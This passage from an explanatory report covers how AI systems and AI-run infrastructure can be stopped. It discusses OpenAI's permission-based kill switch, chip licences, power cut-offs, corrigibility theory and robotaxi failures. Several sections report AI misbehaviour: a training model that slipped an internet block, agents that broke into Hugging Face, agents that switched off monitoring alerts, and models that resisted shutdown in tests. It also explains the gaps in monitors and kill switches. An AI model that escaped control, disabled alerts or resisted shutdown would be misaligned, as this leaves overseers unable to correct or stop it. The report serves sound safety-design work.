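Restarting was also slow, and some parts of Spain had no electricity for 16 hours. Several attempts to rebuild the supply from power stations inside Spain failed, and the regions where this happened had to wait for power from their neighbours.

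### When a cascade dies out

In a larger disconnection in Virginia on 22 July 2026, the feedback worked in the other direction and still stopped by itself. A mechanical failure took out another 230-kilovolt line, and data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. The lost demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect, according to PJM's preliminary account. Overall demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. Operators turned down power stations and brought the balance back within limits in nine minutes.

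The second wave was about 0.37 times the size of the first. In Spain, the second group of trips was about twice the size of the first, and the third was about 1.3 times the size of the second. A cascade dies out if each round is smaller than the one before. The comparison is rough, because other changes were raising the Spanish voltage at the same time. It still suggests measuring the ratio between successive rounds, which an operator would want to know before the first trip.

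Albustami and Taha propose a way to estimate something close to this. For each possible next event, their program calculates the voltage at every protective relay and predicts which relays would trip before the voltage controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that imitated the Iberian mechanism, the program flagged every event that led to a second trip before the controls could respond. Operators often lack the relay settings it needs, so it also marks the plants it can't draw a conclusion about.

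The direct remedy is to have equipment stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. Owners reasonably object that their protection exists to prevent damage, and that data centres have sensitive cooling systems as well as computers. In Spain, part of the answer is to run the grid at a lower voltage. The panel recommended keeping it below 420 kilovolts, having generators respond to the voltage itself, and switching shunt reactors automatically. In Virginia, the faults were so short that batteries could have powered the data centres through them and then let them return to the grid, as many battery systems already do. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), PJM's presentation on the 2026 disconnection, also attributes it to the way the data centres responded to the voltage.

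PJM had the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics once disconnected during minor disturbances, and adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Six days before the 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar customers, with the first due by the end of the year. Those first standards will not cover ride-through, but PJM expects one that does in 2027. Until then, no NERC standard limits how readily a data centre may disconnect from the grid.

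## Can an AI system be built to stop unless it is allowed to run?

OpenAI now runs much of its research computing on this principle. The software that runs its research models checks for permission before producing output, and it produces nothing if the service that grants permission is down. This works well for crashed servers and lost connections. It is less useful when nobody has noticed a problem, when a copy of the model is running on someone else's computers, or when the model itself acts to avoid being stopped, a problem that control rods and spring-loaded valves don't pose.

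### A command that must arrive, or a permission that must continue

Most off switches for software work by sending a stop command. If that command depends on a monitoring program, an engineer on call, a network and the server that runs the model, a fault in any of the four leaves the model running. If each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the command gets through about 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

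An AI system can be built to run only while it has a permission that expires unless renewed. This resembles a train's dead-man device, which applies the brakes if the driver stops responding, and a track circuit, which sets the signal to stop if its current is lost. A permission system is fail-closed if it refuses every request when it can't reach the authority that grants permission. A network fault then stops the model instead of leaving it running, but the system also shuts down unnecessarily more often.

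Permission systems can also have wrong-side failures, as the signalling did at Clapham Junction and Fort Totten. In software, the permission might be out of date or copied from another job, or the program might skip the check.

Who renews the permission also matters. If an engineer has to approve each additional hour of running, the model stops when the engineer falls asleep, but if a program renews the permission automatically, the model can keep running while the engineer sleeps.

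### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI published *Control Room*, which describes a central service for tracking and stopping research jobs. The service covers inference, or running a model to produce output. Training an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, involves a lot of inference because the model has to attempt tasks before anyone can score the results.

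Each job first registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. A job that involves an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches its identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine, the system that runs the model. The model generates a response only if the engine first confirms with Control Room that the job still has permission.

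To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination order with the same identifier. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), Control Room then marks the job as stopped, but the job's own code keeps running and can keep asking for output. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI put the check in the engine because the engines have a few uniform code paths, while researchers' code is scattered and changes often. A badly written research job therefore can't easily disable the stop.

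The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system keeps a cache of recent permission checks and reuses them instead of checking every request. For a job that makes 20 requests a second, one check can replace 700. But if the system stores a permission just before a stop order, it can keep using that permission until it expires. In 35 seconds, a model that writes 100 words a second could produce another 3,500 words, and a thousand copies could produce 3.5 million. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

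If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to research on the most advanced models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. Under this rule, if Control Room were unavailable 0.1% of the time, all this research would stop for almost nine hours a year. Researchers might then look for ways around it, as plant operators do with a safety system that trips too often.

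Control Room is only partly like a dead-man device. The engine has to keep getting permission to run, but Control Room keeps granting it until someone orders a stop. The model therefore stops if the service breaks, but not if a human stops paying attention. A closer copy would also let the safety case expire unless a researcher reviewed it.

The system also has gaps. It covers only research. Raj says OpenAI already has other ways to take down the models its customers use. The system can't refuse requests to a model running outside it, so OpenAI constantly checks for such models. It also cuts off only the model's output. If an agent has already started a program that copies files or sends messages, that program may keep running without the model, as a chemical reaction can continue after its feed valve closes.

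The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own claim. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not released independent test results, a count of how often it has stopped jobs this way or figures for false alerts.

### Which stage of the stop takes the time

An incident on 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, shows why a fast switch may not stop a system quickly. A model in training got around a block on internet access and exchanged messages with an outside chatbot. Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı* is the source for most of the times below. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* is the source for the human review, which it says began three minutes after the alert was raised.

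| Time | Event | Stage of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model reaches the outside network | None yet |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alarm of the highest priority | Noticing |
| About 10:05 | A person begins to review the alarm | Deciding |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | Carrying out |

Noticing took 12 minutes, and deciding to stop and then stopping took another 152. Deciding probably took most of that time, because Business Today describes the team investigating while the training run continued. OpenAI already had a rule requiring responders to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, as The Next Web (2026) had reported on 2 September. Under that rule, the run should have stopped by about 10:32, two hours before it did.

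A 35-second switch would have made little difference if the staff had still taken until 12:34 to decide. Letting the monitor trigger the shutdown would help more. The Insider reports that a second model monitors each advanced model in training and can signal Control Room to stop it. OpenAI had said earlier that it wanted fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

An automatic decision to stop an AI system is only as reliable as the monitor that triggers it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, caught 12 sometimes and never caught the other 20, so it would not have triggered a stop for half of the attacks. These attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't give the detection rate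 for ordinary misbehaviour.

The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record. If the later layers look only at what the first has flagged, they reduce false alarms but can't catch anything it missed. The layers then work like two transmitters in a chemical plant that must both register a dangerous reading before the plant shuts down.

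The company also ran its new monitoring on the records of a July incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the designers already knew what had happened, just as the EBR-II analysts had seen the measurements before they improved their models.

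### Why a pause needs a designed restart

A protective pause contributed to an outage at OpenAI on 4 March 2026. The company's software continually moves computing capacity between models. A software circuit breaker, which halts an automatic process, had paused some of this work. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), other programs kept queuing changes during the pause, based on information that was going out of date.

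When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service together. Customers saw errors and delays for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand. The breaker had stopped the changes from running but had not stopped programs from requesting more, so restarting became more dangerous while the system looked safely paused.

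Control Room could have a similar problem, since a stopped job can keep requesting output. If the service fails for an hour and a thousand jobs each retry once a minute, they make 60,000 failed requests. If the system saved those requests, it would restart with a large backlog of work planned for an hour earlier. A safer design would discard old requests, make each job register again and readmit the jobs in small groups. After the March outage, OpenAI said it would prevent queued actions from running in large batches and make it easier to see whether a circuit breaker had tripped.

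The company has restarted its research more gradually than that. After tightening its security rules, OpenAI kept many jobs paused until staff had moved them to the new safeguards, and it prioritized safety work. When it resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, after the September incident, the models no longer had internet access. In both cases, the restart depended on changing the conditions that had led to the pause.

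### Chips whose permission runs out

The need for permission can also be built into the hardware. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) describes a design in which an AI chip would stop working unless it held an unused licence from a regulator. The regulator would sign each licence with a secret digital key, and the chip could check the signature but not produce one. Petrie argued that existing chips with certain common security features could get this licensing system through an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls them.

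The length of the licence determines how fast the regulator can stop a chip. If each licence lasts for a time L and the licences of different chips expire at evenly spread times, then

average time to stop = L/2, and longest time to stop = L.

Longer licences protect honest users from a breakdown at the regulator, but they also let a dangerous system run for longer after the regulator stops renewing its licence. With 30-day licences, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after renewals stopped, and a two-hour breakdown would stop only about 0.3% of chips. With one-hour licences, a chip would run for another 30 minutes on average, but the same breakdown would stop every chip.

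Letting all the licences expire at the same moment would also be unwise. A site with 100,000 one-kilowatt chips would drop 100 megawatts of demand at once, and many sites together could disturb the grid as the Virginia data centres did.

A licence covers every job on a chip, so refusing it stops them all. Petrie also acknowledged that someone with physical access could defeat the firmware version, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be expensive. Chipmakers could make tampering harder by changing the hardware. In September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in the hardware. He argued that much current safety work is in software and assumes that the underlying hardware is secure, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

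### Why cutting the power would be slow

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that US officials could not cut off the electricity quickly within the law, though doing so looks like the simplest way to make a computer safe. The report places this last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

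| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Cut network access or cancel credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
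| 4 | Shut down the site | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force others to cut the network | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection can be enough |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

After the first step, none of the responses happens by default, because each is a command that has to reach the right company and work when it gets there.

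Backup power is the main physical obstacle to the last step. The report cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a 3-megawatt unit with 40,000 litres of fuel can run for about two days. It keeps the computers working whenever grid power fails, whether the cause is lightning or a government order. As with the condenser valves at Fukushima, the safe response to a loss of power depends on the emergency, and the designers chose the response that suits an accidental outage rather than a deliberate shutdown.

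Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a medium-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent in a rented data centre, where the model's developer has no control. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, creates accounts for itself and sends the firm false logs. If no company stops it voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts and find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more possible sites, and they are smaller and harder to spot.

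The report limits its analysis to agents that can't quickly move elsewhere. If an agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

A less drastic step may be enough in many cases. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible interventions into levels, from the physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which a model acts. Whoever has technical control of the switch at a given level may not be the model's developer. Each level also has narrow and broad options, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. Before ordering a stop, officials need to know where the incident originates, what the least disruptive step to end it is, who controls that step and how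 to check that it worked. They can work out who to call long before an emergency.

### A machine with a reason not to stop

Gravity pulls on a control rod the same way whatever the reactor is doing, but an AI agent pursuing a goal may behave differently when someone tries to stop it, because stopping would leave the goal unfinished. This can happen even if the agent doesn't fear anything or value its own existence.

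Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong analysed this in *Corrigibility* (2015). They imagined an agent with a shutdown button that chooses whatever action has the highest expected value by its own measure. Let V be the value it expects if it carries on, S the value if someone presses the button, and p the chance of a press. Its expected value is

(1 − p)V + pS.

Suppose an agent assigns a value V of 100 to continuing to run and a value S of 0 to being shut down, and the probability p that someone presses the shutdown button is 5%. Its expected value is then 95. If disabling the button would reduce V by only 1, doing so would raise the expected value to 99, so by its own measure the agent should disable it. If the designers instead make S larger than V, the agent has a reason to make people press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

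The designers could try to make the two values equal, so that the agent gets full credit for the work it would have done if nobody had pressed the button. The agent then gains nothing from disabling the button, but it also gains nothing from keeping it in working order. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's credit by 1, the agent leaves it broken. It may also build other agents without the button. Soares and colleagues looked for a formula that would make an agent accept shutdown, preserve the means of shutting it down and make sure that any agents it built did the same, but they found none that did all of this.

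One objection is that today's models are not the consistent maximizers of the theory. They learn from huge amounts of text and from feedback on their behaviour, and nobody writes V and S into them. That is a good reason not to treat the theorem-like argument as a forecast, but similar behaviour could still emerge in training, since an agent that gets around obstacles tends to finish more tasks. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, that in controlled tests some advanced models have tried to disable their oversight or avoid being shut down.

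In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two ordinary coding tasks. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports. A stop that depends on an alert doesn't begin if the alert is off, whatever the agents' reason for turning it off. The incident doesn't show that they wanted to avoid being stopped.

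Another objection is that the agent's motives don't matter if the switch is out of its reach. This is largely the idea behind Control Room and chip licences, and it gives a lapsing permission an advantage over a command. An agent can defeat a command by blocking or delaying one message, but to outlast a lapsing permission it has to obtain a new one each time, and forging a signed licence is far harder than cutting a connection. The agent might still steal a valid credential or persuade the person who issues them. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired credentials their operators didn't know about, and that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown.

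In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed giving an AI agent the sole final goal of being shut down. People would shut it down in return for useful work. Such an agent would have little reason to gather money or power for the long term. The goal would also act as a tripwire. If the agent became able to break out of its restrictions, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would warn its developers and leave it harmless.

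With this design, the agent's own abilities push it toward shutdown, much as a control rod's weight pulls it into a reactor core, but this works only if doing the task is the easiest way to be shut down. If a task takes ten hours and a convincing threat takes one, an agent that wants to stop soon has a reason to make the threat. Developers could make shutdown easy to obtain without threats, but then the agent may stop before doing any work. Restarting may also become the dangerous stage if the agent wants to stay off rather than stop once, because it then has a reason to damage the equipment or harm the people that could restart it.

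Training adds further uncertainty, because an agent rewarded for shutting down might instead learn to pursue something that accompanied shutdown in training, such as a particular message on the screen. Nobody can check an agent's goal by inspecting it, as an engineer can check a spring. The proposal is therefore better used as one layer among several than as a replacement for outside controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, takes this kind of layered approach, combining work on the models' behaviour with closed test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

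### What the 2026 proposals would require

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with who may order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. They would also have to report incidents and preserve records for investigators.

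According to a news report republished by Ted Lieu's office, the bill would let the department intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The Next Web reported that the bill was still in committee on 2 September. Its sponsors argue that the government has no suitable power, and say the Department of Commerce had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

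The bill places duties on developers. Those duties would help at the third step of the Brown ladder, but much less in the report's example, where the adapted agent runs on rented computers that the developer can't control. A chip licence could still stop that agent if someone knew which chips it was using.

Feldgoise and colleagues list the House bill alongside three other proposals: a bill from Representative Kean, Senate bill 5417 and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. The governor's announcement describes the order as advancing the creation of an AI kill switch, which is an earlier step than legally requiring companies to have one. Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and give too little attention to how to stop it.

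The sponsors' summary of the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention a safe state. In a chemical plant, an engineer who specifies a trip also has to specify the condition it leaves the plant in. For an AI system, a safe state could mean that the model produces no output, programs it started have ended, its credentials no longer work and nobody can restart it without a review. Its definition would also have to cover the people and services that rely on the model. The bill's graduated responses, from a slowdown to a full shutdown, let officials choose how much to stop, but a slower model is not necessarily safer.

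A law could also require regular tests. Suppose a company's shutdown procedure develops a hidden fault once in five years on average, perhaps because someone changes a server and forgets to connect it. Using the formula for chemical plants, the procedure would fail about 10% of the time if staff tested it yearly, and less than 1% of the time if they tested it monthly. The fault rate could easily be higher, because software changes more often than valves do.

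## Can infrastructure that depends on AI be built so that anyone can stop it?

A person with no training can switch off an AI system if its owner provides a clearly marked button that works. Making the equipment it controlled safe is a separate task, and its difficulty depends on what the equipment does without the AI. If the AI only fine-tunes a chemical process, the plant's ordinary controls and safety trips stay in service. A driverless car can stop, but somebody may have to rescue its passengers from a busy road. Electricity and water have to keep flowing, so something else must take over from the AI.

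### A chemical plant with AI above its safety system

On 17 January 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and chemical maker JSR put an AI in charge of a distillation column at a JSR plant. Yokogawa (2022) calls the 35-day trial a world first. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points, partly using waste heat. Conventional automation had not coped with disruptions caused by the weather. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

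The AI learned through reinforcement learning on a simulator of the plant, trying out actions and getting a score for the results. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president for Chemical Processing, reports that it needed about 30 rounds of learning. Engineers then checked its choices against past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.

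The AI moved the valves itself only after that. It ran the column for 840 hours without an operator taking over, and all the product met the standard. The trial ended when the plant closed for scheduled maintenance. Yokogawa (2023) reports that ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's synthetic rubber business, then adopted the system permanently.

Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant kept its alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The AI runs on its own station and exchanges data with the plant's control system, according to PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025). Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

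That principle matters more than the AI's good record. At 95% confidence, 840 hours without a takeover is still compatible with a rate of one every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. ENEOS says the system has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model, which makes a rate above about one problem every 16 months unlikely. If the AI did fail that often, and each failure called on a safety system with the failure probability of 0.0088 calculated earlier, both would fail together about once in 150 years. This estimate holds only if the AI can't interfere with the safety system and the same fault can't disable both.

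Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control, which for this column means adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. The AI has taken over about 140,000 rounds of adjustments in four years, so the operators have had little practice. JSR's production manager said the company tried new technology partly because experienced staff were ageing and it lacked people to replace them. *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (Koul, 2022) quotes a Yokogawa manager as saying that people were still very important for recovering from disturbances and needed knowledge or experience to do it.

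An untrained person could therefore stop the AI but not run the column without it. A safer button would also start a timer. If no qualified operator took over within a few minutes, the plant's own equipment would shut the column down.

Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco have since installed several AI agents at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia to control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. According to early results from the supplier, Yokogawa (2025), the unit uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases), and operators step in much less often. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the companies extended the AI's control in stages and left the safety and interlock functions intact.

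At the German company Evonik Oxeno, AI models recommend operating conditions, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. In one process, a dashboard based on such a model was associated with a 6% average reduction in daily steam use. If the model stops working, the plant may lose that saving, but the process keeps running. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, and each setting that the AI can change will then need a default action for when the AI stops.

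### Robotaxis that can halt but not always safely

A robotaxi that stops in its lane relies partly on the drivers behind it to notice it and avoid a collision, whereas a stopped train keeps the signal behind it at red. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop.

Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping in place. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to move the car out of traffic, a default action suited to minor collisions. The pedestrian was under the car and was dragged about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise told US safety regulators that the car should have stayed where it was, and it recalled the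 software on 950 vehicles.

Waymo's robotaxis had a different problem in the same city on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, as eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

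Such a backlog can form quickly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. If each car requests help once every 20 minutes, the staff receive 50 requests a minute. Twenty workers who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 40 a minute. The queue then grows by 10 cars a minute at first, even though every car and worker is doing what the company planned. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car that has lost its connection can't get an answer.

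Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. The company also changed the software so that the cars would cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the load on remote staff but leaves more of the judgement to the AI. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and cut off power and communications at the same time, while ambulances and fire engines need to get through.

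On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who was told on screen that help would come within five minutes. Nobody came, but the door opened and the passenger got out. Other passengers were stuck in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to leave their cars. Police reported no injuries, though a commentary on the Chinese site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for almost two hours.

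According to the commentary, the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, the cars were fail-safe against a lost connection only in the narrow sense that they stopped. Passengers could open a door and press a button to call for help, but they could not get the car to the side of the road. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a driverless car to cope by itself when its connection or remote help fails.

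Restarting the robotaxis took far longer than stopping them. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that China was again authorizing robotaxis after a suspension of several months. In August, Baidu's cars reappeared in some outlying districts of Wuhan, where the roads are simpler. Some users got rides, while others could order but found no car available.

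### Services that have to continue

Grid operators generally use machine learning to forecast and advise, not to run the grid. Britain's operator, for example, uses machine-learning forecasts of solar power from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. Conventional optimization software typically works out which power stations should run, and simpler automatic controls correct the frequency from second to second.

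If a forecasting model stops producing forecasts, the operators can use an older forecast and keep more generating capacity in reserve. Suppose the typical forecast error is 300 megawatts with the model and 900 without it, and the operators hold reserves of three times the typical error. Losing the model raises the reserve they need from 900 to 2,700 megawatts. The operators can switch off the model without switching off the grid, but they have to plan for the extra 1,800 megawatts to be available before the last good forecast is out of date.

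An AI that dispatched power stations directly would be harder to stop. The conventional software would have to run alongside the AI with current data, ready to take over without a gap, and the control room would need people who still knew how to use that software.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is the clearest example so far of a widely used AI service disappearing without warning. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US export control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed available.

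The stop therefore affected many more people than the order covered. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. According to the legal site Mondaq, Anthropic could not distinguish American users from others. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would allow a narrower stop, but they would have to work on the first attempt.

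Anthropic's statement gave no date for restoring access, so customers couldn't know whether they had to manage without it for hours or months. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the consequences. Hosting the model in the customer's own country wouldn't prevent a shutdown either, because the provider can still connect to the data centre and turn off the service.

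The easiest fallback for many customers would have been another model. Mondaq recommends considering older models, which are often good enough and which governments are less likely to order withdrawn. It also recommends testing a switch to another provider, to older technology or to manual work. Its example is an accountancy firm whose AI agent registers new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. A water company would have to do the same planning, but it could tolerate only a much shorter outage.

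### Design rules from the older machines

Any equipment that an AI controls needs a fixed default action, stored in the equipment itself so that it works without the AI or a network. The action may have to depend on a few conditions. A car, for example, should stay still after any collision that might involve a person, and otherwise leave the traffic lane if it can. Designers have to keep the list of conditions short enough to test every case. This is easier for a valve than for a car, because even parking requires software that can recognize people and other vehicles.

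The AI should also have no way to alter the protection. It may read the safety system's measurements, but not change the limits, silence the alarms or bypass a trip. The 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia is a reason to include some protection that has no software.

Coping time needs a guaranteed minimum that the AI can't use up to save money, like the one proposed for the water tower. That minimum has to include the time people take to notice the AI has stopped. An AI managing a battery or a stock of medicines could run down its reserve just as the tower's software did.

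Stops also need staggering, as the mass disconnections of data centres showed, but a slow stop is dangerous if the AI itself is doing harm. A system can therefore remove the AI's control immediately and bring in the replacement controls gradually. Suppose an AI runs 40 water pumps. A stop order can cut its control of all 40 at once, leaving each pump at its present speed. Simple level controls can then take over in groups of four, a minute apart, with the last group changing over nine minutes after the first. This protects the electricity supply and the pipes from 40 simultaneous changes.

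The last rule is to hold regular, unannounced trials in which an untrained person tries to stop the system. The organizers might choose a visitor or a new office worker, tell them only that something is wrong, and record how long they take to find and use the control. A trained crew would stand by. The trial must continue after the person uses the control, to check that the equipment reaches its safe state and stays there for the promised time.

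It takes 59 successes in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that at least 95% of such attempts would succeed. One site holding monthly trials would need almost five years, but an operator with 59 similar sites could hold one trial at each. The cost is lower if some trials coincide with planned shutdowns, such as the one that ended the JSR test.

The trial also has to check the AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill" to confirm that an agent told to stop has lost its access and is no longer doing anything. It recommends running the drill with several agents working together, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated in ways that separate tests could have missed. Kiteworks, a data security software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organizations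 had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, but even a much lower figure would be a concern.

The main objection to a button that anyone can press is that someone will press it needlessly. If 10,000 people pass it each day and one in a million does so, the operator will have about four false stops a year. A cover and an alarm can reduce that number, and limiting each button to one unit reduces the damage. As a further safeguard, the passenger emergency handle on many modern trains alerts the driver, who can delay the brakes until the train has left a tunnel. This lets an untrained person demand a stop without having to choose a safe place for it.

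### Five stages in four systems

The table shows how the stages of a stop could work in four AI-controlled systems that follow these rules.

| Stage | Chemical plant | Robotaxi fleet | Water supply | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Separate sensors, or anyone who sees a leak | The car's sensors, a timer on its data link, or a passenger | A level gauge in the tower, or anyone who sees it | Instruments and control room staff |
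| Deciding | A fixed limit, or anyone who presses the button | A collision, a lost link, or a passenger who presses the button | A minimum level, or anyone who presses the button | Trained staff, apart from automatic local protection |
| Carrying out | Springs move the valves to their safe positions | Software in the car parks it, or keeps it still after a collision | Simple level controls run the pumps | Conventional software takes over and staff add reserve |
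| Holding the safe state | Operators check temperature and pressure | Police or company staff protect the car and remove it | The tower supplies water for its coping time if the pumps fail | Staff balance supply and demand continuously |
| Restarting | Engineers find the cause and restart the unit | The company returns cars in small groups | Staff return pumps to the AI in groups | Staff return tasks to the AI one at a time |

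An untrained person can begin a stop at the chemical plant, in the car or at the waterworks, as long as the system is in a state from which the default action is safe. A full batch reactor would not meet that condition, however well the stop button worked. On a grid, an untrained person could at most take control away from the AI, and only if the conventional software was ready to take over. Trained people are still needed to keep a grid steady and to restart all four systems.

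### What official requirements cover

The closest match to these rules is guidance on AI in industrial control systems from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner organizations. It recommends that owners of critical infrastructure have a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control, and that they set thresholds for triggering it. Their safety procedures should cover how the AI might fail and how to bypass it, and their contracts with suppliers should let the operator turn AI features off.

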